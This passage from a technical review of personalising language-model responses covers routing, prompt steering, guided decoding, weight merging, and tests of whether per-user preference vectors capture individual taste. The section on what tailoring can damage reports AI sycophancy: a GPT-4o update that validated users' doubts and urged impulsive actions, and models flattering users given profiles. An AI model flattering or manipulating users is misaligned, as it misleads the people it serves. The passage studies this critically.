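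The researchers then collected ten models' responses to 4,916 prompts and drew 1,000 simulated users from the fitted population. For each way of choosing a response, they calculated how often these users would prefer the chosen response to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model for the average user. They tested prompt instructions on 100 of the prompts with 100 simulated users.

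| Method | Responses generated | Win rate over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among ten models' responses, knowing only the prompt | 10 | 54% |
| Choose among ten models' responses, knowing the prompt and the user | 10 | 65% |
| Choose among ten Gemini responses, knowing the prompt and the user | 10 | 61% |
| Choose a model beforehand from the prompt | 1 | 50% |
| Choose a model beforehand from 40 past choices | 1 | 53% |
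| Choose a model beforehand from both | 1 | 54% |
| State the user's tastes in Gemini's prompt | 1 | 68% |
| Choose a model for the user, then state the tastes in its prompt | 1 | 72% |
| Choose among six models' ordinary and steered responses | 12 | 77% |

Most of the benefit of routing comes from information about the user. On the reward scale, the router that uses only the prompt gains 0.25, and the one that also uses information about the user gains 0.81. Choosing among different models helps only the second router. With the prompt alone, choosing among ten Gemini responses works slightly better than choosing among ten models (56% against 54%). Users disagree about which model is best, and for 53% of them it is not Gemini.

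The 65% win rate is for a system that knows each user's tastes exactly. In another simulation, the system learned them using the posterior update for logistic choices. In each round, it showed the user two responses, one from the model that currently looked best for that user and one from another model chosen at random. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between the two routers. Forty closed 58% and raised the win rate to 60%.

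Choosing a model before generation does much worse, partly because one model's responses to the same prompt vary so much that even a perfect forecast of each model's average reward would miss unusually good individual responses. The forecasts were also poor. They captured 41% of the personalised gain in the main test, while a rule that used each model's average reward over four responses captured 65% on a smaller set of prompts. The text of a prompt can show that it will be hard for every model, but that doesn't help to choose between them.

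One way to tailor a response is to put the user's preferences in the prompt as instructions. Fradkin and colleagues took each simulated user's largest deviations from the average style preferences, up to four, and turned each into a fixed sentence. They used only deviations larger than 0.35, which is enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing a response to 59%. For one user, they told Gemini to keep the answer short, leave out links and emoji, and keep its claims measured. This method requires only one generation and a few extra words in the prompt. However, the instructions don't reflect the size of each weight, so a user who mildly prefers brevity gets the same instruction as one who strongly prefers it. After 40 comparisons, instructions based on learned preferences gave 63% of the gain from instructions based on the exact preferences, partly because the estimates were cautious and fewer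 deviations passed the threshold.

The instructions fit the individual user. Judged by the average user's tastes instead, the steered responses beat fresh Gemini responses written without instructions only 49% of the time.

All these percentages come from the choice model fitted to the old votes, not from people voting on the new responses. This favours prompting especially, because its instructions ask for the features that raise the choice model's score. Links produced 42% of the gain from steering, and a link raises the score whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, steering would win 61% of the time and routing 64%, though combining them would still win 71%. The calculations also assume that a user's tastes persist from one prompt to the next. The ten models are well behind current ones, so the ordering of the methods is more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages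 are.

Puech and colleagues choose among their six teaching personas instead of using free-form instructions. This limits the system to styles that somebody has written and tested, but the feedback is then about the same styles the system will use.

### Guiding the text as the model writes it

Instead of picking from a pool, a system can shift the language model's probabilities toward what the user likes. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes y, the tilted model writes it with probability

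π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,y)/τ).

This distribution maximizes the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, so a larger τ keeps it closer to the original model. In the earlier example, τ = 1 raises A's probability from 20% to 34%, and τ = 0.2 raises it to 83%.

Tilting too hard can ruin the text. Suppose the system measures detail by length, with no upper limit, and one in a thousand of the model's responses is a very long ramble that earns a reward of 3. The probability of a ramble is still below 2% at τ = 1, but rises above 99% at τ = 0.2.

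The formula is also hard to apply exactly, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The exact rule multiplies each token's probability by the average of exp(θ·φ/τ) over every way the original model might finish the text. Practical methods replace this average with a score for the unfinished text, but it is hard to tell from half a response how long or how well organised the whole will be.

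Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, learn that score from the user's choices while the model writes. In place of θ·φ they use a small neural network r, and they choose the token v with the highest

π₀(v | text so far) + ω·r(text so far, followed by v).

In each round, T-POP does the following:

1. It writes one response by always taking the token with the highest score.
2. It writes a second response using the same score plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is √(dᵀV⁻¹d), where d is the difference between the network's gradients for the two texts. The gradients take the place of the feature vectors in a linear bandit.
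3. The user picks one of the two responses.
4. T-POP refits the network to all the choices so far by penalised logistic regression.

Once it has learned enough, it stops exploring and writes only the first kind of response. The language model itself never changes.

T-POP adds the reward to a token's probability, whereas the tilting formula would add it to the log probability. With a reward weight of ω = 1, a token with probability 0.01 outscores one with probability 0.90 if its reward is 0.9 higher. On the log scale, its reward would have to be 4.5 higher. T-POP reduces this risk by considering only the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step, but a 500-token response still requires scoring about 20,000 partial texts. In tests of different weights, alignment peaked near ω = 1 and fell at 2 and 5, where the network's reward began to outweigh the language model's probabilities, which favor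 fluent text.

GPT-4o simulated users who wanted responses that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. T-POP's scores from a separate reward model rose quickly over the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60. On average, they were 14.7% higher than those of Amulet, the strongest competing method. GPT-4o also judged T-POP's responses better than untailored ones 94% of the time. Asking for the attribute in the prompt won 89% of the time, averaged over the same tests, so T-POP gained about five percentage points for preferences that fit in one word. It should be more useful for preferences that users can't describe.

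A test with corrupted feedback suggests that much of the measured improvement comes from something other than the user's preferences. Qu and colleagues measured a score of 0.656 with the simulated user's clean choices and 0.451 with an untrained network. When they flipped half of the choices, which left almost no information in them, the score was 0.610. When they flipped 90%, so that most pointed the wrong way, it was 0.493, still above the untrained network.

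Ma and colleagues also tried guiding generation, using their ranker only where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. One guided response was about as good as the best of two to four ordinary ones, both on average across the short-text datasets and on average across the long-answer datasets. On news headlines, one of the short-text datasets, it was worse than a single ordinary response. Guidance saves computation, but so far it achieves only a small part of the improvement that a good selector gets by choosing from a large pool of responses.

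### Merging models trained on different rewards

A developer can also prepare the model's weights in advance. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one copy of a language model for each of K reward functions, then average the copies' weights:

merged weights = λ₁w₁ + … + λ_K w_K, where the λs are nonnegative and sum to 1.

If a user's reward is a weighted average of the K rewards, the simplest choice for λ is the same weights. The tilting formula partly justifies this. If each copy has learned π₀ exp(rᵢ/τ), multiplying the copies' probabilities, each raised to the power λᵢ, gives a model tilted toward the user's mixture of rewards. Averaging the copies' parameters only approximates this, but the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

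The approximation worked well in tests with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For news summaries, one reward function measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. Varying λ produced trade-offs close to those from training a separate model for each mixture, but required only two training runs. Averaging works because all the copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. Models trained from scratch can't be averaged this way.

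The method needs a training run for every dimension of taste, and because λ can't be negative, it needs a copy of the model trained for brevity to serve Paul, who dislikes detail. A service with many users also has to store or assemble a different model for each mixture. Prompting now achieves much of the same effect for style without training. The news example shows a risk common to all these methods, which is that a user's λ can make responses more complete but less factually accurate.

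### What tailoring to choices can damage

In the model that Fradkin and colleagues fitted, 16% of users give accuracy no weight, so a router that follows their preferences ignores errors. The exact share is uncertain. A version of the model that allows negative weights fits equally well and has 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers, while a version with three groups of users fits better and gives 35% a weight close to zero. Some of these users may have been unable to spot the errors.

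Even a user who cares about accuracy can be served a wrong answer. For someone with an average weight on accuracy, a response graded 3 for accuracy earns 1.3 points less reward than one graded 10. If this user's taste for links is one standard deviation above average, a link adds 1.44 points, so the system would choose a mostly wrong answer with a link over a correct answer without one.

The router that knows the user also picks weaker models. They average 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini and 68 for the models picked by the router that knows only the prompt. This shows that choosing by users' tastes leads to different models than choosing by benchmark scores, but it doesn't prove that the chosen responses are less accurate. A weaker model can answer an easy question correctly, and the router takes each response's accuracy grade into account.

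Flattery is harder to detect than a factual error, because the user may enjoy it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this weakened the primary reward signal. Some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI went ahead because users in A/B tests had rated it well. Learning a separate preference vector for each user from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have had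 the same problem.

Voters favor agreeable responses less than this case suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much responses agreed with claims in users' messages. In Arena, voters preferred the more agreeable response in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and in the rest the two responses were equally agreeable. This 8-point gap rose to 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, annotators slightly favored the less agreeable response to such claims. But a small average gap across many people can hide users who strongly prefer to hear that they are right, and a personal vector is designed to find such users.

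Adding personal information to the prompt has a clearer effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions that invited agreement with a doubtful claim. Putting a paragraph about the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points overall. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, and the paragraphs described whole people. An instruction to keep answers short gives a model much less to agree with, so prompts built from style weights may be safer than written profiles, but nobody has tested this directly.

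Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that 13 models given profiles or memories flattered users, made irrelevant personal references and gave narrower advice. They report that these problems grew by 62%, 46% and 42% on average. To measure narrowing, they generated answers to 100 open-ended questions for 50 personas and checked which useful options each persona never received. One of their flattery scores measures how far a response drifts from a general one toward the user's preferences, so it probably counts some successful tailoring as harm. *OP-Bench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in one test by checking whether an assistant will confirm a memory it never stored.

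### Limits on what the vector can change

The most direct protection is a constraint on the choice:

serve the yᵢ with the highest θ·φ(x,yᵢ) among candidates with an accuracy grade of at least a.

With a = 7, the system rejects the answer graded 3, however much the user likes its links. A large fixed weight on accuracy would be weaker, because a strong enough preference could still outweigh it. A separate safety check can likewise remove unsafe candidates before the system uses the vector to rank the rest. The system also needs a fallback for when no candidate passes.

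The constraint's reliability depends on the grader's. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model regrade a sample of responses. The two models gave 81% of the responses the same accuracy rating (low, middle or high), but the second agreed on only 46% of those the first had rated middle. A threshold in the middle range would therefore reject some good answers and pass some bad ones.

A developer can also restrict θ to matters of style and give accuracy and safety the same weights for everyone. Li and colleagues likewise concede that people may reasonably share a preference for factuality. But a preference for a feature left out of the vector can still affect the weights of related features. If a user likes responses that agree with him, and these are usually warmer in tone, the system will pick warm responses, many of which also agree with him. It is better to measure agreement, include it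 in the fit, and set its weight to zero when choosing responses. The training pairs must then include some warm responses that disagree.

Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, constrain a whole series of responses instead of each one. Their router keeps costs low while requiring that

P(share of satisfactory responses ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

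With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 80% of responses must be satisfactory, with 95% probability. For each request, the router picks the model with the lowest value of

cost − λ·(optimistic estimate of the chance of satisfying the user).

It then updates the weight on dissatisfaction, λ, by adding η(1 − ε + ρ − Y), where η is a step size, ρ is a safety buffer and Y is 1 for a satisfactory response and 0 otherwise. λ never goes below zero. Without the buffer, one failure would raise λ four times as much as one success would lower it. As λ rises, the router moves to models that are more likely to satisfy the user, even if they cost more. The method also requires a fallback model whose known satisfaction rate is above the target.

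Anjarlekar and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of requests, the router meets the constraint and its extra cost grows only with the square root of the number of requests, up to logarithmic factors. With these settings and only 1,000 requests, however, the buffer in the proof is 0.47, which makes the target 127% satisfaction, so λ would rise after every response, good or bad. λ can fall after successes only if the series is longer than about 5,500 requests. Their simulations used 1,000 requests, presumably with a smaller buffer, and met the constraint in almost every trial. Without the buffer or the updates to λ, the router almost never met it.

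The constraint concerns satisfaction, so it can't prevent flattery if Y is the user's own verdict. A user who enjoys praise will report that 80% of the responses were fine. Y has to come from a fact-check to protect accuracy. The 80% quota is also unsuitable for safety, since it permits one failure in five.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out a user's written profile when a question calls for correction. A style vector could still be used on such questions, with the accuracy check applied first.

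### Seeing and resetting the vector

A list of weights reveals less than the conversations behind it, but it can still be sensitive. A strong preference for short sentences and simple words may indicate that the user is a child, a language learner or someone with a reading difficulty. Written profiles can hold much more. The profiles Wang and colleagues tested included information about physical and mental health, and the models' responses sometimes included personal details where they weren't needed.

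Users should be able to see what the system has inferred about them and delete it. If the features are named, the system can show their weights and let the user change them. A learned basis has no fixed axes, so it makes more sense to show predictions, such as which of two sample responses the system expects the user to prefer.

A reset has to delete the stored feedback as well as θ, or the next fit will restore the old vector. The user's choices may also have shaped the shared features and the prior, and removing that influence would require retraining. After a reset, the system uses the population's average tastes, so Paul would again get the detailed explanations that most other users prefer until he had given enough new feedback to shift his vector.

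## Testing whether the vector captures the person

A vector that predicts a user's choices better than chance may reflect her own tastes, or only what most people like. If it reflects only common tastes, one shared vector would work just as well for everyone, and the system wouldn't need to ask each user for feedback.

### Controls for a fair test

Suppose a method has learned every user's vector perfectly. The table shows how often different vectors would correctly predict a user's choice between responses A and B from the heat pump example, in two populations.

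| Vector used to predict | 70% like Ines, 30% like Paul | Everyone like Ines |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 69% | 69% |
| Population vector | 58% | 69% |
| Another user's, picked at random | 53% | 69% |
| None (a coin toss) | 50% | 50% |

The method beats random guessing by 19 points in both populations, although the second has no individual differences to learn. A general-purpose reward model can also be a weak baseline, because a method can beat it by learning preferences that all the users share. For example, if the test users all like detail and the reward model doesn't reflect this, any method fitted to their votes will beat it, with or without personal weights.

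A better baseline is a population vector fitted to the same votes with the same features. It is also the practical alternative, because a service could use it without asking a new user anything. But a user's own vector can contain information about her and still predict her choices less accurately than the population vector, because it is fitted to far fewer answers. Comparing her vector with another user's avoids this problem, because the two are about equally noisy. If her own predicts her choices better, it must contain something specific to her. PReF's trial with volunteers did not include this comparison.

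The test should also use new prompts, since a model can memorise which response won on a prompt it has seen. It should include new users, to check that the shared features work for people whose choices were not used to learn them. If a method finds no individual tastes, it may be bad at detecting them. Researchers can check this by adding an artificial taste to the data and seeing whether the method recovers it.

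### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran all these controls. They split each user's weights into a part w̄ that everyone shares and a personal deviation δ:

reward = eᵀV(w̄ + δ).

As in LoRe, e is the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model produces for a response, and V contains the shared base functions. Weights can be negative, as in PReF. The method fits V, w̄ and every δ together, with separate penalties on the shared and personal parts. Setting every δ to zero afterwards leaves only the population vector w̄, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed.

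They first tested their method on 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The general-purpose reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and their method predicted 67.0%. Removing every person's individual term changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The whole three-point gain therefore came from the shared vector. If the reward model had been the only baseline, the gain would have looked like successful personalisation.

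Removing the penalty on personal deviations, which could have hidden a real effect, made no difference (−0.0012 ± 0.0024). The personal terms also did not help among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

Eldagla and colleagues tested on new users by fitting the shared parts on 140 people, freezing those parts, and learning only a deviation for each of the other 60. The margins are standard deviations over three runs.

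| Comparisons from the new user | Population vector | With a personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The fit didn't improve accuracy at any number of comparisons. With five comparisons, accuracy fell by 0.012, which is no larger than the variation between runs, so the fit may have done no harm. The population vector beat the general-purpose reward model by 2.9 points on these new people, about the same margin as on the people it had learned from.

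PRISM has more people (1,029) but only about 15 comparisons for each. In this dataset, a person's own vector predicted their choices no better than someone else's did.

The method did recover planted tastes in two controls. In the first, 60 simulated users judged the same pool of responses, each liking some traits and disliking others. In one run, users' own vectors predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single shared vector. Averaged over four runs, a user's own vector was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. In the second control, the researchers planted opposite tastes in two groups of users by altering the numbers that represent PRISM's real responses. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only 15 comparisons per user.

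Both planted signals were very strong, though. The simulated users never made mistakes, and they judged only pairs where they had a clear preference. In the PRISM control, the weakest planted taste changed each pair along one direction by half the typical distance between two responses. Each response is represented by 4,096 numbers, so two real responses typically differ along a random direction by only 1/64 of that distance. The planted difference was therefore about 32 times as large as a typical one. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a much weaker taste.

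### The formatting error in LoRe's data

The same team found a likely reason why others could not reproduce LoRe's lead on PRISM. LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the reward model in brackets and quotation marks. A model could predict every choice from the brackets alone. LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices with this bug and about 59% without it, the same as the general-purpose reward model.

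Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates the bug inflated the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, because the published accuracy for new people on PRISM was 71%, well below 98%.

Comparing a user's vector with other users' vectors would have exposed the bug. The bug made all of LoRe's base functions converge on the direction that detects brackets, so any user's weights would have predicted every user's choices equally well. Testing on new people and new prompts did not expose it, because the rejected responses in those tests also had brackets.

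LoRe scored 3.2 points below the general-purpose reward model on the Community Alignment data, which both methods received in the same corrected format. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones. With a single base function, it nearly matched the reward model, which suggests that the extra functions mostly helped it memorise the training choices.

### Other tests that found little individual signal

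According to Kang, Rezk and colleagues (2025) similarly found that baselines without personalisation often matched or beat personalised methods, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting responses.

A method can also score well on a benchmark without any information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the response written to satisfy the list up to 75.9% of the time without any information about the user.

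A model with no information about the user can score above 70% on this benchmark, partly because the rejected responses were also worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A personalised method with 70% accuracy would therefore be well above chance but still worse than the model without user information. Versions of VPL and PAL trained for the benchmark mostly scored below an ordinary reward model of the same size. This is weak evidence against personal vectors, because the benchmark has only one question per user and these methods need several.

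In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues, who developed the small ranker for best-of-N selection, swapped fitted parameters between users. They used a dataset in which a language model explains why a product or business suits a user. PReF, LoRe, PAL, VPL and another method learned each user's parameters from labelled pairs, then picked one of 64 candidate explanations. The researchers scored each pick by its word overlap with what the user had written. On Amazon products, near-random selection scored 0.196 and PReF scored 0.260. Giving each user someone else's parameters changed each trained method's score by at most 0.0008, which is little more than 1% of PReF's gain over near-random selection.

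However, the language model had each user's profile in its prompt when it wrote the candidates, so they were already tailored and the learned parameters may have had little to add. The labels were also based on word overlap rather than on anyone's choice between two responses. The result shows that these methods can improve selection without using individual tastes, but not that they would fail on candidates written without a user's profile.

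### Evidence that people differ

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust two models' scores after each vote, and 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry fit. With the Bradley–Terry fit, the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

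But small samples would produce low correlations even if everyone had the same tastes. These users asked 59 questions on average, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. A win rate measured from six votes has a sampling error of about 0.2, so its correlation with the true rate would be about 0.6. For a user with only 25 votes, it would be about 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.43 leaves some room for real differences in taste, but less than it seems to.

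The figure of 0.04 is harder to explain by differences in taste, since both methods used the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry fit is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that the fit is unstable with so few votes, because a model that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. Ranking the models separately from each half of a user's votes and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

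Even a stable difference in rankings may not come from taste. One user may ask mostly about code and another mostly for stories, and some models are better at code. The researchers found that users' topics and writing styles helped predict their Elo ratings of the models, reducing the average error by 35%. But they picked the best predictor using the same 18 users they tested it on, so this figure is probably too optimistic.

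Differences between groups are easier to detect, because each group has many votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyses about 89,000 Arena votes and finds much more agreement within a language than within random groups. Five rankings together covered 96% of the votes, while one overall ranking covered only 21% to the same standard. Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but ranked last of 52 for conversations in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic. Some of the difference between languages must reflect how well the models write each one. The data also don't identify voters, so they can't show whether two speakers of the same language have different tastes.

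Fradkin and colleagues' estimate of the spread of tastes in Arena has a related problem, because they treated each vote as coming from a separate user. Two simple populations would both have the standard deviation of 1.5 that they estimated for links. In one, half the users always have a weight of 1.5 on links and half always have −1.5. In the other, every user has a weight of 1.5 on half of her visits and −1.5 on the rest. A single vote from each user would look the same in both populations, because the weight on any visit is equally likely to be 1.5 or −1.5.

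Comparing two votes from each user, cast on different visits, would distinguish the populations. If both votes are between a response with a link and an otherwise equal one without, a user with a fixed taste makes the same choice 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a user whose taste changes at random. A personal vector is useful only in the population with fixed tastes. Real users are probably somewhere in between, and features that depend on the prompt could account for some of the variation from visit to visit.

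### Why the results may conflict

**Too few comparisons.** A user's own vector predicts better than the population vector only if its estimation error is smaller than her distance from the average. Suppose the feature differences z have variance 1 and vary independently. Each answer adds at most ¼ to the precision of a weight, so n answers leave an error variance of at least about 4/n. If users' weights have a standard deviation of τ around the average, the population vector's error variance is τ². An unpenalised personal fit therefore starts to win only when

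n > 4/τ².

This takes about 44 answers when τ = 0.3 and about 400 when τ = 0.1. With fewer answers, a good prior keeps the personal fit from doing worse than the population vector, but it can't supply the missing information.

By this rule, PRISM's 15 or so comparisons per person are enough only if τ is above about 0.5, so too little data per person is a good explanation for its null result. On Community Alignment, training used about 60% of each person's data, or 135 comparisons for the median person. That should be enough for any τ above 0.17, and a τ of 0.17 would only shift a choice from 50% to 54%. Too little data per person is therefore a poor explanation for the Community Alignment result. But 200 people may still be too few to learn which of the many possible directions they differ in.

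The features may miss some of a user's tastes. Repeated judgments in an earlier study implied a ceiling of about 80% accuracy. If the ceiling is similar for Community Alignment, tastes that the features don't capture could explain much of the gap between 67% and that ceiling. The 4,096 features come from a reward model trained to predict what people in general prefer, and it may represent quality more clearly than style.

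Length would be an easy feature to check. Picking the longer response by word count predicted only 50.8% of the choices in Community Alignment. Either length hardly matters to these people, or some prefer long responses and others prefer short ones, so their preferences cancel out in the average. Fitting a separate length weight for each person would show which is true, and would need far less data than fitting a full vector.

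**Prompts that elicit no disagreement.** Suppose only one pair in fifty has a link in just one response, and knowing the user's taste for links raises accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 80%. Overall accuracy then rises by only 0.6 points, though the user may care a lot about links. Researchers could find such tastes by separately scoring the pairs on which users' vectors make opposite predictions. In the control with simulated users, by design, at least two users chose differently on 37% of the pairs.

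All three explanations could be true at once. The planted signals suggest that the method would have found strong, stable tastes that affect many pairs and that the reward model represents clearly, so people in these datasets probably don't have such tastes. They may still have weaker tastes, or ones that matter only on certain prompts, but finding those will take data from people who each judge many pairs chosen to make them disagree.

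### Simulated users and automatic judges

Most of the published gains from preference vectors come from tests on simulated users, whose preferences the researchers chose. These tests show that a method can recover preferences of a certain kind, but not that real people have preferences of that kind.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, measured how much real conversations and human judgments differ from synthetic ones. They had a language model infer lasting facts about users from their conversations, then asked people to check those facts. The share of facts that people found doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The most common mistake was generalising from too little evidence, such as deciding that a user "is learning French" from one translation request.

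Next, three people and five language models judged which facts should affect the response to a new prompt. The people marked about 20% as relevant, and the models marked 40% to 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people, and 0.30 between a model and a person. Agreement between several automatic judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right about people.

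Finally, the models wrote responses using only the facts that most of the three people had marked as relevant. The same people rated 54.6% of these responses equal to or worse than untailored ones. Every automatic judge gave higher ratings than the people did, and the best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with theirs. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while people rated these responses about the same as others. The models that mentioned facts most often when writing also favored such mentions most when judging. With five models, this pattern is only suggestive, but it matters for any experiment where one model both writes and judges the responses.

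The three people had to guess the preferences of the strangers they were judging for. They may have missed a detail the user would have appreciated, or accepted one the user would have found intrusive.

### Responses judged by the people they were for

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this problem. Its 87 participants judged responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Each participant built a profile from their ChatGPT history and recent events in their life. For each question, a language model wrote one response using nine relevant profile entries and one without them. The instructions asked only which response participants would rather receive, so they were free to choose the less personal one.

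The researchers tried three instructions for using the profile, with these results:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the response with memory | Preferred the one without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

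With the ordinary instruction (middle row), participants preferred the response without memory slightly more often. The 3.2-point gap could easily be chance, since the standard error would be about 3 points even if all 821 judgments in the study had used that instruction. Personal information therefore brought no clear benefit on average, and pushing the model to use more of it probably made responses worse.

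The effect also seems to depend on the model. With the ordinary instruction, participants preferred memory more often when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, but preferred the version without it 59.5% of the time when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. (These breakdowns are only a rough guide, because no mix of the three models' results gives the overall figures in the table.)

The researchers selected the 15 pairs out of 100 per participant in which memory changed the response most, so memory would make less difference to most responses in everyday use. A profile full of facts also differs from a style vector, and a response can follow someone's taste for brevity without mentioning anything personal. But the study measures how much a tailored response is worth to the person it was written for, which accuracy in predicting past votes doesn't measure.

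Automatic judges would have given a result much more favourable to memory. On the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the response with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, given the same question and memories, chose it 67.2% of the time, and a general-purpose reward model chose it 81.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with the participants on 58% of these pairs and the reward model on 53%, about as often as always picking the response without memory would (55%).

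The study's own reward model, which used the same weights for everyone, did better, at 72.8%. Personal information enters the model only through its features, such as how relevant the stored memories are to the question. The two largest weights were on headings and length, which don't depend on who is asking.
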